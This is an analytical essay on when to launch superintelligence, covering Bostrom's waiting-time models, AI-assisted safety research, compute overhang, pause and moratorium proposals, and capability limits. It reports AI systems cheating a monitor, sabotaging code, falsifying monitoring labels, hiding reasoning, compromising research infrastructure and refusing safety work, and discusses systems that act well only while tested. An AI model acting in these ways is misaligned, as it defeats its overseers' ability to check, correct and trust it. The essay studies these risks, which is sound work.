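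Rivalry could produce this kind of failure. In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader objected that fear of conquest can lead countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner also note that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model competition between AI firms. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of doom depends on whether resources are above a certain cutoff.

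Timing is also a problem. Risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts to fall about 25 years from now, whereas OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 25-year figure is not a forecast, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the settings to make the graph clear. Still, wealth that arrives in the 2040s cannot pay for precautions in the 2020s, unless the prospect of that wealth persuades people to be careful now, an effect the model does include.

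Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that growth lowers risk in their model largely because it brings strict regulation sooner, and they say their results do not support Andreessen's opposition to heavy regulation of AI. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, uses the model to suggest that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". But the model supports speeding up technology in general, and speeding up one dangerous technology ahead of the rest could raise risk.

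### Testing the premises

The impersonal arguments only work if people who may never exist count morally. Many people doubt that we owe it to possible people to create them, since nobody is disappointed by never being born. But ignoring possible people also has awkward results. As Bostrom noted in 2003, almost any large decision changes which people later meet and have children, and so who is born. On a strict person-affecting view, a policy that left the twenty-third century poisoned might therefore wrong nobody, because the people living then would not have existed without the policy.

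Counting possible people for much less than existing ones does not produce a workable compromise, because Bostrom's numbers are so large. Two people actually die each second. Even if a possible life counted for only a billionth as much as an existing one, his cautious estimate would make each second of delay as bad as 10,000 deaths. Someone who takes both views seriously therefore needs another way to combine them, such as giving each a fixed share of influence over the decision.

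The future must also be long. If the yearly risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% forever, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, and 1% of that is ten years, not 10 million. The larger figure therefore holds only if the time of perils ends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted that it will end without defending the claim well, and they offer their model partly as an answer.

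Then there is the question of whether the future would be good. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, because most people think life is worth living even now and an advanced civilisation could surely provide decent conditions. But a civilisation that could do so might choose not to. If a surviving humanity had a one-in-four chance of creating a future as bad as the alternative is good, survival would be worth half as much. If bad futures were likelier than good ones, there would be no impersonal reason to reach the stars at all, let alone quickly. (A superintelligence that killed everyone might also settle the galaxies itself, and people who regard AIs as worthy successors would not call that a waste.)

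The hardest premise to defend is that anyone can estimate small changes in risk. Haggstrom recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In 2016, Haggstrom wrote that he would feel "extremely uneasy" if politicians took this literally as a guide to policy. His unease seems right, because nobody can tell whether a given law reduces the risk by a millionth of a point or increases it by the same amount, and vast stakes magnify the harm as much as the benefit. Even large effects are uncertain. Gan observes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The impersonal case for caution is therefore much stronger for measures that might reduce the risk by whole percentage points.

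### The side that Bostrom left out

Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves all of this for future work, apart from a footnote summarising some earlier literature. The choice surprised readers, since *Astronomical Waste* had helped persuade many of them to put safety first. Haggstrom found it "very uncharacteristic" and argued that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, because a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before he publishes the other half of the analysis.

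In the final section of the 2003 paper, however, Bostrom wrote that someone who cares only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, since those people must survive long enough to benefit. Some readers welcomed the new paper for taking up that view, which they thought deserved more weight than speculation about the next million years. One critic answered that the choice of view had settled the result in advance. By the same reasoning, he said, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

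Bostrom replied that working out what follows from a single view is normal in philosophy, and that his earlier papers had done the same for the impersonal view. He also thought governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than all possible people, since they spend far more on current comforts than on storing nuclear waste safely. The critic agreed that governments care less about future generations but denied that they are indifferent to extinction. He expected almost any politician to call it a catastrophe if everyone alive became infertile but otherwise lived happily to the end, although on the view in Bostrom's paper nothing would have gone wrong.

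## How long it is worth waiting for safer systems

The 97% threshold does not account for the option of launching later. Waiting gives safety research time to lower the chance that the launch kills everyone, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime.

### When waiting stops paying

Let p be the chance that a launch now would kill everyone, and suppose that safety research reduces p at a rate of s a year. As before, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch, which gives each survivor another 1/m₁ years on average. A year's wait changes the average person's expected lifespan in three ways:

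- The launch becomes safer, which adds about s × p/m₁ years.
- The person lives through the year itself, which adds one more.
- A fraction m₀ of people die before the launch, and each loses the (1 − p)/m₁ years that it would have offered them on average.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the two gains exceed the loss. Multiplying everything by m₁ gives

s × p + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p), which means p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

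The best time to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s). If it is already lower than that, more waiting costs more than it gains. Bostrom reaches the same result in an appendix by writing out the expected lifespan for a launch at any time t and finding where it peaks. If the risk starts at p₀, the best wait is

t = (1/s) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Binder's model, which takes the impersonal view, has a simpler version of the same rule. The best time to launch is when p reaches δ/(δ + s), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, a risk that a successful launch would end.

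### Three cases

Take Bostrom's figures of m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, and suppose that a launch today would carry a 50% risk.

- If the risk falls by 10% a year, s is 0.105 (slightly above 0.10 because s is a continuous rate). The best time to launch is when the risk reaches 0.0243/0.130, or 19%, which takes about 9 years.
- If it falls by 50% a year, s is 0.69. The target is 3.4%, which takes about 4 years.
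- If it falls by 1% a year, s is 0.01 and the target is 69%. The risk is already below that, so the best time to launch is now.

In the first case, waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

Very fast and very slow progress in safety research both favour an early launch. Fast progress soon removes most of the danger, leaving little to wait for, while with slow progress people die during the wait and the risk barely falls. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than about 2.3% a year. The longest worthwhile wait is about nine and a half years, when the risk falls by about 8% a year. An early launch carries a risk of a few percent or less when progress is very fast, but one in two when it is very slow.

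In the model, how long a person should want to wait depends on their age. In the 10% case, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait nearly 13 years, while someone with five years left should want to launch immediately.

On the impersonal view, the wait is much longer. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year and the same 10% yearly progress, the best time to launch under Binder's rule is when the risk from launching has fallen to about 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes 38 years.

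The death rate is the weakest number in the three cases. A constant rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 2.5% of people die in the first year of waiting, more than three times the real figure of about 0.75%. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so fewer would die during a short wait than the model assumes. The rule still holds when death rates change, provided that m₀ is the rate at the time of the launch. If the rate starts at 0.75% and rises by a quarter of a percentage point each decade as today's population ages, the best wait increases from 9 years to 16 in the 10% case, and from zero to about 9 years in the 1% case.

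### Impatience and a better life

If people discount the future at a rate of ρ a year, the denominator becomes m₀ + ρ + s. This lowers the target and lengthens the wait, because a failed launch would destroy years that are nearer than most of the years a successful launch would add. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the best choice in the 1% case changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years, by which time half the people in the model have died.

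A better life after the launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount and 10% yearly progress, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at a risk above 34%, because people who want to reach that life also want to survive the launch. Impatience can also shorten the wait, because impatient people dislike putting off the improvement. If life after the launch is ten times as good as life now, adding a 3% discount cuts the wait with 10% yearly progress from about 9 years to 4.

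The table shows the best wait in years if the starting risk is 50%. The first four rows use Bostrom's figures, and the last uses the more realistic death rates.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 3% discount | 29 | 11.3 | 3.9 |
| 3% discount, life twice as good | 0 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| The same, with extra years worth less (γ = 0.26) | 4.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
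| Basic model, realistic death rates | 9 | 16 | 5.4 |

How long it is worth waiting hardly depends on people's values if safety research is fast, but if it is slow, different values can favor anything from launching now to waiting a generation. Even with Bostrom's medium settings, in the fourth row, the risk at launch is 48% if research is slow, 21% if its speed is intermediate and 4% if it is fast.

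### Reaching AGI and then pausing

So far the model assumes that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a two-phase model. Phase 1 lasts until AGI exists, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between then and full deployment.

He expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of phase 2. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Afterwards they can examine the real system, run it under restrictions and use its own abilities to help them. He calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall", and in his examples it runs as follows:

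| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d | Unlimited | 2% |

The first stage cuts the risk by 30% in less than four months, and the risk has nearly halved by the end of the second stage.

Suppose AGI is five years away, launching it today would carry a 50% risk, and safety research reduces that risk by 5% a year in the meantime. The risk will have fallen to 39% when AGI arrives. Bostrom calculates that the best pause is then 1.3 years, which reduces the risk to 20%.

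If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best choice in the model would be to have it immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch five years earlier, at a 26% risk of extinction. On these assumptions, launching five years earlier justifies six more percentage points of risk. This is the basis for the advice "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If a year of research achieves more once AGI exists, it makes sense to reach AGI quickly and use some of the time saved for a pause. If the starting risk is 80%, it is no longer worth launching before AGI would have arrived by default.

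The advice to reach AGI early and then pause depends on the burst of safety progress that follows AGI. If safety improved by 5% a year throughout, a year before AGI would be worth as much as a year after it, and nobody would gain by reaching AGI early in order to pause. The recommended pauses also depend heavily on how Bostrom divides phase 2. Across eight scenarios and seven starting risks, his table lists a pause in 44 cases. In 32 of them the pause lasts 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are exactly the points at which he assumes that progress slows down. "Pause until the rapid gains end" is a sensible rule, but nobody can use the model to find out when they will end.

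### Launching when the tests look good

Researchers can also use a pause to learn how dangerous a system is. In Bostrom's last model, nobody knows the risk when AGI arrives. It is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails the test equals its current risk. After each result, they revise their estimate and decide whether to launch or keep working.

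The average risk has fallen to 40% by the time of the first test. Safe systems pass more often than dangerous ones, so a pass lowers the estimate to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. Researchers therefore launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it fails.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the pause before launch. In the scenario with AGI five years away, it lengthens Bostrom's average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, good results justify an earlier launch, so testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15% to 17%. The overall benefit is always below 4%, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

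### Does better AI speed up safety research?

The best evidence for a burst comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026). They gave teams of five AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, up to 48 hours to correct one fault at a time in small open models. The ten faults included deception, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and got a score before trying again. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy a stronger model's behaviour, and the evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

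For every fault, the agents' best method also improved results on a test they had not been working towards. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Some gains were partial. On sycophancy, for example, the full set-up closed 23% of the gap to perfect behaviour in one run and 29% in another.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to devise a method. The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents because they had about 150 scored attempts and could learn from each result, whereas the humans could not revise their ideas. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so AI makes large numbers of attempts affordable.

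Another experiment is closer to the situation Bostrom has in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 brought that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covers only the same ten faults.

Anthropic has made quick progress on another measurable problem. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as effectively as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, with an automated system.

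These results show that AI can speed up safety research when a computer can score each attempt quickly. The burst in Bostrom's model has to reduce the chance of extinction, which nobody can score. Chen and colleagues point out that serious faults may appear only after an AI has been working for days, and they worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. The first stage of Bostrom's pause lasts about 110 days. In that time, one chip could run more than 5,000 half-hour trials but only 36 three-day trials.

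When experiments are slow, researchers need to choose the right ones, and AI is still poor at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good proposals for safety research from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt strongly and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another researcher would pick the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and most of the others did little better than chance.

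With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 reached 69% when the two proposals answered different questions. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Even so, the test gives little reason to think that AI can yet take over choosing what to study.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI research generally. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and the study compared these with what human researchers published in 2026. The models found the right topics but rarely the concrete approaches that people went on to use. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on chance of success. Poor judgement did not hold back Chen's agents, because they could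 be wrong a hundred times and keep trying. They did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea.

Researchers can now examine real AI systems, but the systems are still not easy to understand. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, long aimed at a complete account of how they work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar turn at Google DeepMind in 2025. Anthropic's team changed direction partly because its work has become more urgent now that it has real misbehaviour to investigate.

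Another reason is that newer models may be getting harder to monitor. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In Bostrom's phase 2, researchers study a single unchanging system, but in practice some of what they learn from one system may not apply to the next.

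Researchers must also be able to trust the AI that helps them. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents produced, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four earlier models, though two of them often refused to help with the research. But in July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code and falsifying the labels used to monitor other AIs.

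The evidence therefore supports a smaller burst than the one Bostrom assumes. Suppose half the danger comes from faults that computers can measure and falls at his rapid rates, while the other half comes from problems that need slow experiments and good judgement and falls by 5% a year. The first 1.3 years of the pause would then cut the total risk by 27% instead of 48%.

The burst may also begin before AGI arrives. Chen's agents ran on a model already on the market, and Anthropic's automated system is in use now. If AI keeps getting better at safety work as AGI approaches, the last year or two before AGI could be nearly as productive as the pause after it. This possibility weakens the case for rushing through that period.

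### What the models leave out

Bostrom assumes that a dangerous system fails tests in proportion to its danger. But a system that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. If dangerous systems did this half the time, passing the first test would lower the estimated risk from 40% to only 34%, instead of 24%. If they did it every time, passing any number of tests would not lower the estimate. Because of this problem, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the larger models in their study more likely to notice that they were being tested.

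Time is also a poor stand-in for work. The formula treats s as a fact about the world, but s depends on how many people and chips a developer assigns to safety. A pause in which nobody does safety research has an s of zero, and people die waiting for nothing. (A pause can also do active harm, for instance by letting a less careful developer catch up.)

Pauses before release are currently much shorter than Bostrom's. SecureBio, an outside group, tested whether OpenAI's model could help someone misuse biology. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, and the model went on sale four days later. Those 22 days are only a fifth of the first stage of Bostrom's pause, but the tests did make a difference. They showed that an early version, with an outer layer of filters switched off, rarely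 refused requests for help in evading biological screening, so OpenAI replaced it with one that refused them all.

Developers can also respond differently to similar results. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Britain's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model in the world at individual hacking tasks. It seemed nearly as good as Anthropic's Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public, while OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 and relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses. Bostrom's model has one decision-maker, who launches when the evidence justifies it, but with several developers the launch date depends on the one willing to accept the most risk.

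Binder noticed that because of this, good safety research can make people less safe. Suppose a government thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by its enemies. If the risk from launching falls by 10% a year, the government should launch at about 9% under his rule, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk reaches 1%. If the risk is 12% when researchers publish a technique that cuts it to 8%, the government launches immediately instead of waiting another three years. Publishing the technique makes everyone less safe if others could have used those years to persuade the government to hold back.

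## Whether slowing down could make the arrival more dangerous

Some people who fear superintelligence still oppose slowing down, because they think a pause would make its arrival more abrupt. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in 2023 that AGI would probably develop more gradually if it came sooner, since less unused computing power would have built up by then. This safety case for speed has three premises:

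1. Chips and algorithms keep improving while a pause holds back training.
2. When the pause ends, developers quickly use everything that has built up.
3. A sudden jump in ability is more dangerous than the same progress in small steps.

### Overhang

Overhang is the computing power and algorithms that build up unused during a pause. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold every year. If a pause keeps training at its present scale for three years, the first run afterwards can be 4³, or 64, times as large as the last one before the pause. If algorithms also become three times as efficient every year, that first run has the effect of one about 1,700 (64 × 3³) times as large as the last one before the pause.

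Overhang is harmful because developers skip the weaker systems they would otherwise have built first. It does not make AI more powerful than it would have been by then, since developers would have reached that point in three years without a pause. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at 32 times today's scale. With steady growth, developers get there in two and a half years, after working with systems 4 and 16 times as large as today's. After a three-year pause, their first run takes them past it. The pause delays the danger by six months, but developers lose the chance to work with smaller systems that might have shown warning signs.

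Bostrom lists a jump of this kind among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that the world would have had no chance to adapt to weaker AI first. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until consumer hardware can run superintelligence, and then nobody can control who builds it.

Weaker systems teach lessons. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks in July 2026 after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure, and a company that had skipped that generation of models would have had no such incident to react to. But people also need time to learn from what they see. Faster development brings more new systems each year but leaves fewer months to study each one, while a pause gives people years with the systems they already have. The extra time matters especially for laws, which can take years to pass.

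### How large the jump would be

The 64-fold figure assumes that a pause has no effect on the supply of chips. Suppose that better chips account for 1.4-fold growth a year, and that the rest comes from companies buying more chips. If a ban on larger training runs stopped the extra buying, the increase over three years would be 1.4³, or about 2.7-fold. The actual increase would probably be between these two figures, because companies would still earn money from their existing models and want chips to run them.

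Governments could also lift a pause in stages. If they let training runs grow fourfold every six months after a three-year pause, developers would take three years to catch up with the old trend. They would still pass through every intermediate size, but would have only half as long at each.

Almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a blog post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. If a company moves chips from research to other uses, it can move them back. If it delays using its new models, it has better ones in reserve. A cap on the ability of new models lets unused algorithms pile up, and these can leak or be stolen by rivals. Larsen and colleagues think an overhang is harmful on balance only if the faster progress later does more harm than the extra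 time did good.

A pause can be designed to reduce this danger. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers test each new model for a fixed period before using it for anything else. She would let them keep training the model during that period, partly because delaying the training itself would create an algorithmic overhang.

These arguments rest on arithmetic and modelling, because AI has not had the long pause and restart needed to test them. The nearest historical case is probably the start of the deep learning boom in 2012. Gaming chips had been improving for years before researchers in Toronto used two of them to train a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The largest training runs then grew much faster than chips improved, which suggests that unused hardware capacity can allow very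 rapid growth. But the growth took years, partly because companies had to build larger clusters and learn how to use them, so the first run after a pause might not use up the whole overhang.

Even if overhang is a serious danger, speeding up now may not prevent it. Using chips early leaves fewer for a later jump only if their supply is nearly fixed. But successful AI products attract money for more chips, so speeding up may bring dangerous capabilities sooner without reducing the hardware available when developers reach them.

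The abrupt jump in AI progress that a pause might cause could also happen without one. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects AI to accelerate AI research dramatically in 2027 and thinks superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows down.

### Who pauses, and for how long

A pause lasts only until someone outside it catches up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that uses its lead to work on safety therefore has a few months at most. It must also first gain that lead, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks a leader can offset this by setting an example that other companies feel pressure to follow. In *On Dario's Second Pacing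 the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that this encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, and that even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate".

A government moratorium binds domestic rivals but not foreign ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates how much time different groups of countries could gain. The table combines its figures with Amodei's.

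| Who pauses | Time before others catch up | Who catches up |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company | A few months | Its American rivals |
| The United States | About six months | Chinese companies |
| The United States and China | Probably a couple of years | Developers in other countries |
| Every country | Potentially decades | Secret projects, if they escape detection |

Bostrom finds that if safety improves quickly once AGI exists, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years. On these figures, a single company or the United States acting alone could manage only the shortest of those pauses.

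The American estimate may be too low. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If that halved their speed, a six-month lead would last a year.

Amodei wants AI development to slow down but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) favors stopping AI research and development as soon as possible, using the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could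 without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

### The 2025 proposal for an international ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed the agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are strict enough to ban a repeat of the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations.

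To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 could exceed the lower limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. A serious secret project would therefore need many more chips, which would be harder to hide.

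The limits on computing power would lose their effect as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, within about 15 months a legal training run could match the one that produced R1. The agreement would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, and inspectors would interview researchers to check that they were complying.

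These research restrictions would prevent much of the algorithmic overhang. They would do less to prevent a hardware overhang, because people could keep using existing AI and companies could add chips to run it. A country that left the agreement could then use those chips for training. According to the 2025 proposal, the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but the political will does not exist, and new methods of developing AI could make the plan less effective.

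### Other ways a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, including overhang. He does not estimate how likely they are.

Slowing down could move dangerous work elsewhere instead of stopping it. Developers could go underground or move to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could push AI into the military, where there would be less openness and more interest in destructive uses. Countries could also cheat on a treaty or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. The best reply is to include governments' own projects in the restrictions and verify compliance without relying on trust. The 2025 proposal would support separate checks by the United States and China, so neither would have to believe the other's assurances. Exempting the armed forces would remove that protection.

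Bostrom also worries that demands for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify competition. This objection was weaker by late 2026, because governments were already largely aware of that importance. The United States was restricting exports of AI chips, and Amodei notes that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Timing a pause is a harder problem. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them lose credibility. Jurkovic thinks that if the leading company fails to solve alignment as AI progress accelerates, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or very strong slowdown within 6 to 12 months. On that view, pausing too late is the greater danger. But if 2028 passes without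 a catastrophe, people who made forecasts like his will lose credibility, as Bostrom describes.

Governments and companies can prepare for a pause without committing to a date. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to publish how they use their computing power and let independent auditors check the figures. Relatively little is lost by doing this if the danger turns out to be distant, and if it is close, regulators will already have a way to tell whether a company has slowed down. Bostrom also worries that hurried laws will produce paperwork without reducing the real risks. Audited figures could help with this too, because the way companies use their computing power directly affects the pace of development.

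Enforcing a pause could concentrate power. Bostrom fears that a control apparatus strong enough to enforce a pause would push the world toward totalitarianism. The 2025 proposal acknowledges this risk but considers it smaller than on the current path, where a few people could use AI for surveillance and repression. The limit of 16 chips would affect almost no owners of ordinary computers. The research restrictions are more troubling, because inspectors would have to police ideas as well as machines, and the list of forbidden subjects could grow.

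A short pause could also become permanent, either by law or through repeated extensions. Under the 2025 proposal, the ban would end once people could develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades. For someone who counts only people now alive, a ban that long is not very different from a permanent one, since many of them would die before it ended. Governments could make a permanent pause less likely by agreeing in advance on what would end it, although researchers might never meet those conditions. Governments could also require a new vote to extend the pause, but then it might end before the safety work was done.

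The remaining dangers are mostly political and economic. A pause could cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. A campaign for a pause could radicalise some supporters, or lead AI companies to play down the risks and sideline safety researchers. Larsen and Dean partly answer the economic worry. In their example, a company does less research to make AI more capable and increases the share of its computing power that serves customers from 19% to 51%, so it could earn more from its existing models during the slowdown.

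There are also signs that the industry will not unite against safety researchers. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. As Bostrom says, even a failed campaign might persuade companies to spend more on safety as a more acceptable alternative.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

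In November 2026, Anthropic tried a small version of a leader's pause when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. Amodei, who announced the delay, said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights.

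Lifland calculates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research. Staff and AI agents can keep improving algorithms, and the new model can use those improvements when its training starts in January. Larsen and Dean explain that to slow AI down, a developer must reduce an input to research, such as chips or labour, or use it less efficiently. A narrow restriction can easily fail to do either, as OpenAI's limits on Astra did in August.

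Some people doubted that Anthropic had given up much. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied to such doubts by noting that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That would reduce the labour going into more capable AI, and so could matter more than the delay. The overhang should be small, because if computing power grows fourfold a year, it grows by about 17% in six weeks.

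Amodei also wants a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic continued it throughout the coming period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

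Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, look at superintelligence instead. They find that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They use the AI Futures Project's model, so their results do not independently support Lifland's.

A 14-day wait before researchers can use each new model can slow progress more than a single six-week delay, because the wait repeats and its effects add up. The slowdown is limited, though, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is usually almost as good.

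A much larger slowdown would require cutting the research itself. Larsen and Dean propose that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, compared with 64% in their example of a company today. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by a year. They doubt this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to put a more lasting policy in place.

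### Limits on how capable AI may become

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman still consider it imperative to build smarter AI. They propose a series of checkpoints, and how long developers stop at each would depend on how quickly safety improves.

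A limit on capability requires a way to measure capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4. The model's log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A lower loss means better predictions.

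Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

This measure has an advantage over the 2025 proposal's limits on computing power because it also accounts for improvements in algorithms. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes this point in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

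Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using it as a limit because it does not measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, and so misses much of what makes models capable. He also argues that loss is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where the limit would not apply.

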